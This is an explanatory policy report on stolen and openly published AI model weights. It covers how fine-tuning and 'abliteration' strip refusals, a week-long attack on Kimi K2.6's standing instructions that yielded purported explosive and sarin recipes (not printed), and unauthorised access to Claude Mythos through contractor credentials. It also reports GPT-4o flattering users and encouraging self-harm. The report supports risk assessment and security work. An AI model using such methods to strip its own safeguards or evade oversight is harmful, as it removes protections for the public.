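# Stolen and Openly Released AI Model Weights as Routes to Misuse

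## What do stolen and released weights have in common, and where do they differ?

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones, so the weights hold what the model has learned. When somebody types a question, software uses the weights to calculate an answer. Anyone with the weights, compatible software and powerful enough computers can do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison.

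The developer decides who gets a model's weights, at least at first. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers use these closed models through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other programs can reach the model). The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are, since most of these developers don't release their training data and training code. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers inspect a model, speakers of small languages adapt it, and hospitals run it without sending patients' records to another company.

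Stolen weights are those of a closed model that somebody has copied without permission. The thief may be an insider or an outsider, and anything from an amateur to a state. RAND, an American research institute, divides this range into five grades of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5). If someone other than the developer then posts the files publicly, that is a leak. Developers publish weights all the time, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft up to December 2025. Claims about what a thief would do with a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its day, therefore rest on reasoning and on what people already do with published weights.

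### Why possession defeats most safeguards

Developers put safeguards against misuse both in the model and in the service around it. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. In the service, separate programs called filters scan inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. The company can also check who its customers are, monitor usage for signs of abuse, and close accounts. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

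The company can also shut off access to the model entirely. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported the suspension within hours.

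The developer's external safeguards are not part of the weights. A person who runs the model on their own or rented hardware need not install the filters. Their requests never pass through the developer's computers, so the developer cannot monitor them, close an account or shut off access. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call it trivial for someone with the model to disable its external safety tools.

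Refusals do travel with the weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data, can remove them. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's safeguards, so defences built into the weights can at best make removing them laborious. Many people have already removed refusals from published models. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the word "abliterated", a term for models stripped of their refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one competent team can strip a model and post the result for ordinary users to download. A thief who keeps the files private has to do the work alone.

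Users can get around a closed model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking, and Anthropic concedes in its own statement that perfect resistance is probably beyond any current model. NTIA, the US government agency for telecommunications policy, notes in its report on widely available weights that customers have also weakened refusals by fine-tuning closed models through the developer's API. In these cases, the developer may notice the abuse and can then patch the model or cut the user off. Once someone has the weights, the developer loses this chance to intervene, whether that person downloaded the weights or stole them.

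### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the old one.

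Hosting sites can take files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual users. Removal does little to stop a determined person once others have saved or reposted the files. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can therefore never undo an open release, but can still release a closed model later.

A theft of weights is just as hard to undo as a release, though for a somewhat different reason. There may be only one illicit copy, and the police could in principle seize it, but they would first have to know that it exists and where it is.

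The main similarity between stolen and released weights is that the developer can no longer see how the model is used, fine-tuning can remove its refusals, and copies cannot be recalled. Bengio and colleagues accordingly expect stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of published ones, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". One reason they give is that a thief does not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push a company towards caution. A further reason is that a developer who plans to publish can harden the model beforehand, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, whereas the developer of a closed model may have relied on safeguards in the service.

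### Marginal risk

Evidence that a model without safeguards could help somebody do harm does not show how much harm its theft or release would add, because the person might have got the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) centres its analysis on marginal risk, which it defines as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or pre-existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. Extended to theft, the term means the harm people could do with the stolen copy beyond what they could do without it.

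To estimate the risk that open models add, Kapoor and colleagues ask an analyst to identify the threat and the people behind it, establish the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence of added risk. The analyst must also consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an added risk.

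How much risk a set of weights adds depends heavily on the baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, which covered the practical know-how and troubleshooting that matter for biological risk. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

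How much risk the release added depends on the baseline. Compared with a person using a search engine, the added risk might be large, because the release gave that person free, unmonitored access to something close to expert answers, though the test did not measure how well people do with a search engine alone. Compared with the models already available for download, the release added almost nothing on this measure, because R1-0528 and Kimi K2 were already among them. Compared with OpenAI's own closed service, the release offered no extra skill, only freedom from oversight.

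Someone who stole OpenAI's closed model that August would have gained an advantage of 1.2 points on this one test over a model anybody could download. The gap could be much wider on another test or in another month.

NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it goes beyond what already published weights, closed models and non-AI technologies make possible. It also warns that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another, which applies to any argument that compares a new model with existing ones. Bengio and colleagues worry that each release may add only a little risk to the one before, and that these additions can sum to a large increase that no single assessment would reveal.

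Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated it low for open models that search software for security flaws, on the stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Two years later Anthropic limited its closed model Claude Mythos to selected partners because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. The definition of marginal risk still holds, but the 2024 rating should not be applied to the models of 2026, least of all to a stolen copy of one that its developer had judged too dangerous for general sale.

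### Six differences

The two routes part company on six points, and the comparison turns on them. The table gives the plain case of each.

| | Published weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | Anyone who downloads them | The thief, and whoever the thief passes them to |
| Effort to run the model | Hardware; the software is usually public | Hardware, and software that the thief may not have |
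| Capability relative to what is public | Becomes part of what is public | Higher, if the closed model is ahead |
| Secrecy | The developer announces the release | The theft may stay hidden, even from the developer |
| Benefit to defenders | They can use the same model | None, unless the weights leak |
| Legality | Lawful to hold, under a licence | Unlawful to take |

### Cases in between

Real arrangements often fall between theft and open release. A developer may offer a gated download, in which only approved people receive the weights. This limits the number of holders and lets the developer know who they are, but each holder has a full copy that the developer no longer controls, so one careless recipient can leak the weights. Meta restricted access to LLaMA, a language model it released in early 2023, but the files had leaked online by March. Kapoor and colleagues cite the leak as evidence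 that such restrictions are hard to enforce, and that weights released under them may in effect be public.

Other developers release a model in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings. It then offered wider access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example for others to follow (Z.AI is one of the two organisations behind their document). During the early stages, the developer keeps control of the model and can stop the release. Once the full weights are published, GLM-5.3 belongs in the left-hand column of the table like any other open-weight model.

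Developers sometimes install a model on a large customer's computers under contract, without releasing the weights to the public. The customer holds the weights lawfully, is typically one of very few holders, and is bound by terms that a thief would ignore. The contract and the technical set-up determine how much the developer can still see. Installing the model there also gives thieves another place to steal it from.

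Unauthorised use of a service is different from theft of weights, although headlines often conflate the two. In April 2026, a small group from a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, they used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, together with information from a data leak at another company. They built simple websites with the model and apparently attacked nobody. Anthropic said it was investigating, and there was no sign that the group had got beyond the contractor's environment. They could use the model but did not obtain its weights, and access that depends on credentials ends when the company revokes them.

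Distillation causes the most confusion, because officials call it theft. It means training one model on the outputs of another to pass on some of its abilities. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing". Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. Whether or not distillation counts as theft, the distiller never obtains the original model's weights. The distiller sends requests to the closed service, as any customer does, and gets a new model that resembles the original in some respects and may fall short of it in others.

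## Who ends up holding the weights?

A developer that publishes weights openly cannot control who downloads them. Casper and colleagues report more than three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, but this figure is only a rough guide to how many people hold the model. A company's servers may download the same files repeatedly, and a single downloaded copy can serve thousands of people.

Chinese developers' models made up 41 percent of downloads in the year before March 2026, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by the Canadian developer Cohere and reported in The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Cohere sells rival models to governments and gains if officials grow wary of free Chinese ones, but the figures come from Hugging Face.

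Many of the holders are ordinary businesses. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have all used Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory among the uses. An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party identified the companies. It found that such models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The chairmen of the two committees want American companies to stop relying on Chinese technology, and they compare these models with Huawei's network equipment. American models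 would be just as hard to track, and Casper and colleagues make the same point about open-weight models in general.

### What people have done with published weights

The clearest record of misuse involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, among other sources. Published weights contribute directly to this harm because the people who make these images need a generator they can alter and run where no company sees the requests.

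For text models, the evidence is mostly about supply. Besides the thousands of models stripped of their refusals, Casper and colleagues mention 2025 research that identified variants fine-tuned to perform malicious tasks. Presumably the people who made these variants, or others, wanted to use them. But an unrestricted model on a website is not itself a crime, and some people remove refusals for research or because the refusals get in the way of lawful work. A count of such models doesn't show how many victims there were or whether a model made a difference to an attacker.

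A case from 2026 comes closer to showing actual harm. Within days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese-made, open-source tool for testing computer defences, and a DeepSeek model powered it. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to its models, so the attacker may not have used a downloaded copy. A skilled attacker might also have got in with older tools.

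The committee expects the problem to worsen as models improve. In September 2026 an American frontier developer that competes with Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It judged the model's ability comparable to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The committee adds that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. NIST, the US standards agency, made a more modest finding, that the model was the most capable at cyber tasks of any open-weight model released to date. If the developer is right, everyone with the means to run the model gained access to an ability that Anthropic had limited to selected partners.

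All these examples come from investigators who found the images, the altered models or the break-in. Developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so they have no such incidents to report. A tally of published incidents will therefore tend to undercount the misuse of open weights, and comparing it with the number of incidents that developers of closed models report would be misleading.

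### Who could steal a closed model?

A thief has to get past the developer's security, which greatly shortens the list of possible holders. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and sorted attacking operations into five levels of operational capacity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect the know-how behind AI models, uses the same five levels. The figures in the table are rough equivalents, and each level includes the abilities of the levels below it.

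| Level | People and time | Budget, up to | Who operates at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who try many targets at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations, and insiders |
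| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

Attackers at OC4 and OC5 have more money and staff than those at lower levels, and they can also draw on a state's resources, including legal cover, so the people involved need not fear arrest at home. RAND warns that it is much harder for a company to protect its weights from the government of a country where it operates.

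Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that security specialists see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attempts every year. He said capable companies can usually detect and stop them. He recalled that a 15-year-old broke into the US Department of Defense in 1999, and thought it quite unlikely that one could do so now. An attacker at these two levels would probably get frontier weights only if the developer had been careless.

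Theft becomes plausible at OC3, the level of a group of ten professionals with a million dollars. That budget is very small compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model takes to develop, and well-known criminal groups have broken into large companies before. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #192* that hired testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack, the chat system its staff use, in autumn 2026. The testers meant no harm, and a company doesn't keep its weights in a chat system, but the incident makes it harder to assume that only a state could get inside a leading AI company.

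States are the strongest candidates to obtain stolen weights. RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and judged eight likely to be out of reach for attackers at OC1 to OC3 but within reach at OC4 or OC5. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an AI company can become a target without being among a government's top few priorities. Nevo said OC4 is the best most countries can manage.

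Experts disagree far more about these upper levels than about the lower ones. Some told Nevo's team that ordinary good industry practice would keep out even the most capable states, while others thought that nothing physically possible would stop them. Nevo thought that known breaches refuted the first view and that the second was somewhat overstated, since states have historically failed to get some of the information they wanted. RAND describes its highest grade of protection only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest attackers. On this evidence, it seems reasonable to treat OC4 and OC5 as able to take frontier weights if they try hard enough, and OC3 as able to do so when a company's defences are weak or an insider is involved.

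### Insiders

RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang but already has access that the gang would have to gain. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed a lot about other threats.

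Nevo illustrated the problem with a small calculation. Suppose that 50 employees have permission to read a model's complete weights, and that each is 98 percent certain not to steal or leak them. If the employees act independently of one another, the chance that none of them does so is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364

There is about a 36 percent chance (Nevo said 37 percent) that the weights stay safe, and about a 64 percent chance that at least one person takes or leaks them. Nevo added that no chief executive has 50 employees they can trust even that much, since somebody might bribe or blackmail an employee, or win them over to a cause.

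If the company is 98 percent sure that each person with full access won't leak the weights, the chance that nobody leaks is 82 percent with ten people and 13 percent with 100. To have a 90 percent chance of no leak among 50 people, the company would need to be about 99.8 percent sure of each one, and no interview or background check can measure trust that finely. Cutting the number of people with full access is easier. RAND points out that most staff who work with a model don't need to read all of its weights and can use it through interfaces that make copying hard.

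Nevo's 98 percent is an illustration that does not come from data, and he gave no period for it. The public record gives some reason to think it is too low, at least for periods of a few years. If the figure were right and three companies each had 50 people with full access, the chance of no theft or leak at any of them during the period would be about 5 percent. Yet no employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model from a leading closed developer. Either staff are more reliable than the example assumes, or fewer of them have full access, or some thefts have gone unnoticed. Employees' decisions are also not fully independent. A company that treats its staff badly may give many of them a grievance at once, while colleagues who watch each other make each theft less likely.

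The same arithmetic applies to outsiders who can try repeatedly. RAND estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, and noted that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-twenty chance, twenty independent attempts would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A company that learned from each failed attempt would have better odds.

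### What a thief would want

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, argues that selling access to a stolen model is an unpromising way to make money. Banerjee's example is Russia, which lacks the computing power and scale to undercut OpenAI's prices. If the thief sold access to an unreleased model, the developer could release it and win the customers back.

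Banerjee finds a strategic motive more convincing. A government could steal a model that a company is still developing or using only internally, and use it for AI research. If that model made research five times as fast, Banerjee argues, a country that had fallen behind could catch up far more easily. A model that didn't speed up research would be less worth stealing, and the weights alone reveal little about how the developer trained it. Nevo thought the gain could be larger, saying that stolen models might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

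Misuse is the second motive. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. Nevo worried about this more than about economic competition, partly because, he argued, a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after the company has released a better one.

A thief might also sell the weights to another government. Banerjee imagines a price above $100 million but doubts that many buyers would pay it, because probably only countries trying to reach the frontier of AI would be interested, and a free model a few months behind might be good enough for them. Criminals could also threaten to publish the files unless the developer pays, an option Banerjee does not list. Groups at OC3 are familiar with ransom, and it would require neither a buyer nor the computers to run the model.

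Finally, somebody might publish the weights because they believe AI models should be free to all. Banerjee thinks this unlikely, because activists with such views generally can't break into a leading AI company. That objection applies less to insiders, who don't have to break in. The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and of Miqu, a model by the French company Mistral, both seem to have come from people who already had legitimate access. Nevo also observed that, alongside money, the pleasure of pulling off a hack is a surprisingly common motive among less capable hackers.

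A state, by contrast, would probably keep the weights to itself. If it published them or sold access, the original developer could identify its own model. In one method Banerjee describes, the company trains the model in advance to react to a secret phrase, then tries the phrase on the suspect copy. The state would then face a diplomatic dispute over stealing from an American company. Developers would also tighten their security, which could prevent the state from stealing the next, better model. Publishing the weights would also give the state's rivals the model and any advantage it had gained from it. These reasons are strong for a government that is competing in AI and has much to lose, but weaker for one that is already isolated or would gain simply from reducing another country's lead.

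The people most likely to steal a model are mostly not those most likely to use one for mass killing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* classifies attackers by attributes that include technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, money and time, and stealing a frontier model takes a lot of nearly all of them. An individual or small extremist group that wanted to cause mass deaths would usually lack these. A government that has them also has other weapons, and would expect retaliation if it used them. The two groups overlap, however. RAND includes well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, and in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A thief could also sell or leak the files to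 someone more dangerous. But a group that wants to kill at random has little need to steal a model if it can download one nearly as good, so for this group theft adds less danger than publication, unless the stolen copy spreads.

### What the public knows about actual thefts

Alexandra Alper of Reuters wrote in autumn 2026 that few cases were known in which malicious actors had stolen weights (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, machine-translated into French by Reuters). The number depends on what counts as theft. The developers of LLaMA and Miqu had already given those models to outsiders before they leaked, and in 2024 RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of leading models that had leaked irreversibly.

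Alper was reporting on letters dated 30 September 2026 from Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights, and for details of their security. He warned that a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity with a stolen advanced model, and that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click. None of the companies immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The letters show how little outsiders know, since even a senior member of the China committee had to ask the companies what had happened to them.

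A lack of public reports is weak evidence that states have not stolen weights. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions last years before anyone finds them. The experts were talking about attacks in general, before most of today's frontier models existed. A lack of reports is better evidence about activists and criminals, because activists would publish the files and criminals would often ask for money.

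A case in October 2026 came close to a theft of weights. Attackers twice breached Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in the first breach the attackers reached payment information and, in some cases, confidential data and "partially created" AI models. In the second, on 24 October, they accessed tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Nobody had identified those responsible for the second breach. The partially created models belonged to customers, and there is no indication that any was a frontier model. If they were adaptations of open-weight models, as is common at companies that host AI for others, the attackers gained the customers' additions to models they could have downloaded anyway.

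The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 better illustrates secret access by a small group, although nobody reported that the group had taken any weights. Drawing on Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group was still using the model when his story came out later that month. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, the article mentions no copied files.

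Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people probably had access. "It was bound to happen," he told Fortune. He also concluded that China must already have access if a random online group did. That doesn't follow, because the group had a member with contractor access and China may not have had one, though the worry is reasonable. The group's apparently harmless use of the model fits Nevo's remark that some intruders act for fun. A thief who had taken only the files would have needed computers capable of running Mythos, but the group didn't, because the model was already running.

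## What does it take to turn the files into a working, unrestricted model?

A model's weights do nothing on their own, so anyone who has only the files, whether downloaded or stolen, must get the model running themselves.

Software can use the weights only if it follows the model's architecture, which specifies the calculations the model performs and their order. A tokenizer splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each one a number the model can calculate with. Inference software, which runs the finished model, loads the weights onto the chips, divides the work among them and returns the answers. The chips need enough fast memory to hold the weights, and someone has to know how to make these parts work together.

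An open release supplies everything needed to run the model except the chips and a person to set it up, and it makes that person's job much easier. On the Hugging Face page for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI describes the architecture in detail, including the vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and the 896 "experts", sub-networks of which the model uses 16 for each token. The company also recommends inference software and gives example code. For *Kimi K2.6*, an earlier model with about one trillion parameters, it names three publicly available inference programs and points to a guide. Much of that software already worked with K2.6 because the model has the same architecture as its predecessor.

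Releases usually leave out what is needed to train the model again. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found that the French company Mistral AI had published the weights of Mistral Large 3 but not its training code. People can still run a model, or fine-tune it with general tools, without the original training code.

| Part | After a release | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Published in detail | Partly visible in the files; the thief must steal or work out the rest |
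| Tokenizer | Published with the weights | A small separate file that the thief must also copy or reconstruct |
| Inference software | Public programs, often already adapted to the model | The developer's private software, or public programs that the thief adapts |
| Chips | The user rents or buys them, or pays a host | The thief rents or buys them |
| Skill | Guides and ready-made versions replace much of it | Engineers who can manage without a guide |

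Sources disagree somewhat about how much a thief would have to work out. Banerjee writes that stolen weights reveal the architecture, while Nevo, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, said that people can't always infer it fully from the weights. A reader who commented on Banerjee's post suggested that it depends on the file, since a bare list of numbers gives away less than a file that preserves the model's structure. Kimi K3 shows why both views can be right. Somebody with its weights and no documentation could probably count the 896 experts, because each has its own weights. But the weights don't contain the setting that makes the model use 16 experts at a time. An engineer could try several values and see which produced sensible text.

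Nevo called such obstacles "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights. Banerjee adds that a thief who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the company's technical secrets too. Encryption could be a larger obstacle, because a copied file is useless without the key.

An interrupted theft might leave the thief with only some of a model's files. The published Kimi K3, for example, has 96 files, according to the cloud computing company Spheron. Some evidence on whether a thief could rebuild the missing part comes from research on models that developers deliberately split between their own servers and customers' machines. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily rebuild a small hidden portion of a small model, but researchers don't yet understand how the effort grows with the size of the model and of the missing part.

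### The memory arithmetic

Memory decides which machines can run a model at a useful speed. Engineers call each weight a parameter and can store it with more or less precision, measured in bits. Eight bits make one byte, so the memory that the weights occupy is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters therefore takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. NVIDIA lists its H200, a widely used data-centre chip, with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A standard server holds eight of them, for a total of 1,128 GB, and Lenovo Press likewise gives more than 1.1 TB for such a server.

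At 8 bits the model fits on one server with only about 130 GB to spare. The server also needs that memory to store the text it is working on, and long documents or many simultaneous users fill it quickly. At 4 bits more than 600 GB stays free, while at 16 bits the model needs two servers.

Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, makes the parameters less exact and can make the model's answers worse. Even so, 4-bit models have become common. Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate 4-bit quantization, and Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model, takes about 75 percent less memory than the 16-bit version.

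Published files tend to be somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which should take 1.4 TB at 4 bits, but Spheron puts the files at 1.56 TB, presumably because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely. K3 is too big for one H200 server and slightly too big for a server with eight of the newer B200 chips, which CoreWeave lists as having 180 GB each, or 1.44 TB in total. Eight B300 chips, with 270 GB each, can hold it.

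Loading a model is much easier than serving it to thousands of people. Spheron reports that Moonshot advises running K3 on 64 or more chips, but treats this advice as a minor detail, not a minimum. A company with many customers would want about that many chips, while one person who can tolerate slow answers needs far fewer.

### What the computing costs

Almost nobody has to buy these machines, because they can be rented. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a reserved server with eight H200 chips at $47.76 an hour in August 2026. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) advertises a single chip at $4.59 an hour, or about $37 for eight, and half that for capacity that the company can take back. It puts the largest cloud companies' on-demand prices at $10.00 to $10.60 per chip, or at least $80 for eight. Jarvislabs competes with those companies, so its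 comparison favors its own prices, but about $50 an hour for eight chips is a reasonable middle estimate.

An individual could afford this for a short time. At AWS's rate, a day costs $1,146 and a month of continuous use about $34,000. The $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest class of attacker pays for 21 hours, which is plenty of time to question a downloaded model but not enough to run a business on it. An individual is much less likely to have a stolen model than a downloaded one.

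For a criminal group, the rent is a small expense. A million dollars would keep one server running for more than two years. It would probably be harder to find an engineer who can make an undocumented model work and who will keep quiet about it. Renting leaves a customer record with the cloud company, so a group with stolen weights might prefer to buy its own machine.

A state can easily afford one server, but it might want many more, for instance to read a whole population's messages or to give every government laboratory an automated researcher. Renting a thousand H200 servers for a year would cost about $418 million at AWS's rate, similar to the cost of developing a leading model. A chip shortage would therefore limit how much work a government could do with a stolen model, but would not stop it from running the model.

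Rental prices have risen, and machines aren't always available even to people who can pay. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that the same AWS server had earlier gone from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, so the August rate was 38 percent above $34.61. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand rental capacity as sold out for every type of chip in early 2026. Jarvislabs warned in October that "available" on a price page often meant a waiting list. Such a shortage is a bigger obstacle for a newcomer with a credit card than for an organisation that already owns chips.

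### What grows up around a release

Once a developer publishes weights, other people do much of the remaining work and share the results, including compressed copies. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026), posted on Hugging Face on 13 May, is for developers who need a ready-to-run version. Mistral AI made its own compressed version of Mistral Large 3 so that the model could run on one server of eight A100 or H100 chips. At 8 bits, the model's 675 billion parameters would take 675 GB, more than the 640 GB on eight H100 chips. At 4 bits they take about 340 GB.

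Hobbyists compress models further. In *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, ubergarm shares 2-bit copies of the trillion-parameter K2.6 on Hugging Face. Two bits per parameter comes to about 250 GB, and Chan, in *Kimi K2.6 Setup Guide*, gives the same figure as the minimum memory needed to run K2.6 locally. Chan considers that beyond consumer hardware.

Even K3 can run outside a data centre. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes running a compressed copy of about 817 GB on four Apple desktop computers with a combined 2 TB of memory. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, offers K3 at 861 GB and at 553 GiB (about 594 GB). Compression reduces the model's quality. Unsloth reports a "top-1 accuracy" of about 90 percent for the larger copy and about 79 percent for the smaller one, which apparently measures how often the copy and the full model agree on the most likely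 next token. A different token isn't always worse, but if the smaller copy differs from the full model on one token in five, it may well go wrong on a long task.

Users of a hosted model don't need their own hardware to run it. NVIDIA (2026) has offered K2.6 as a trial service since 29 April, and Featherless offers a similar service (*Kimi K2.6*). Chan recommends hosting to most people who would otherwise run the model themselves, at roughly $0.60 per million input tokens, about as much text as several long novels. A host sees the requests and can close an account, which restores some of the oversight lost when the weights were published. But hosts set their own rules without the original developer's input, and a customer who loses one account can try another company.

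Variants without refusals are the part of this supply that matters most for misuse. CBS News counted more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" on Hugging Face and quotes Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, as saying that "Every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it." The count can't confirm his claim, since many results may be copies of the same variant, and his company sells protection against such problems. But the count does show that someone who wants a model without refusals can usually look for one instead of making it.

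Making an unrestricted model may also be cheap. Casper and colleagues observe that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models cost more to alter, and the House Homeland Security Committee estimated a few thousand dollars for Zhipu's. Once one person has altered a model and shared it, others can download it without needing the money or skill to alter it themselves.

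An altered copy isn't always needed. Mindgard got the ordinary K2.6 to drop its restrictions by interfering with the standing instructions the model receives. The model then produced what purported to be recipes for explosives and the nerve agent sarin, though CBS News mentions no independent check that they would have worked. This took professionals a week, longer than it takes to find a ready-made unrestricted variant.

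A thief benefits from only part of this. The thief can use published methods for compressing a model or removing its refusals, which an engineer can adapt to a stolen model with some effort. But ready-made compressed or unrestricted versions of the stolen model are not available, because nobody else outside the developer has the weights. To get strangers to compress or host the model, the thief would have to give them the weights.

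### Do compute needs keep misuse in a few hands?

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues argued that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing and expertise that the risk of their misuse is "concentrated among well-resourced actors". If they are right, a model's size gives the public some protection even after its weights are out.

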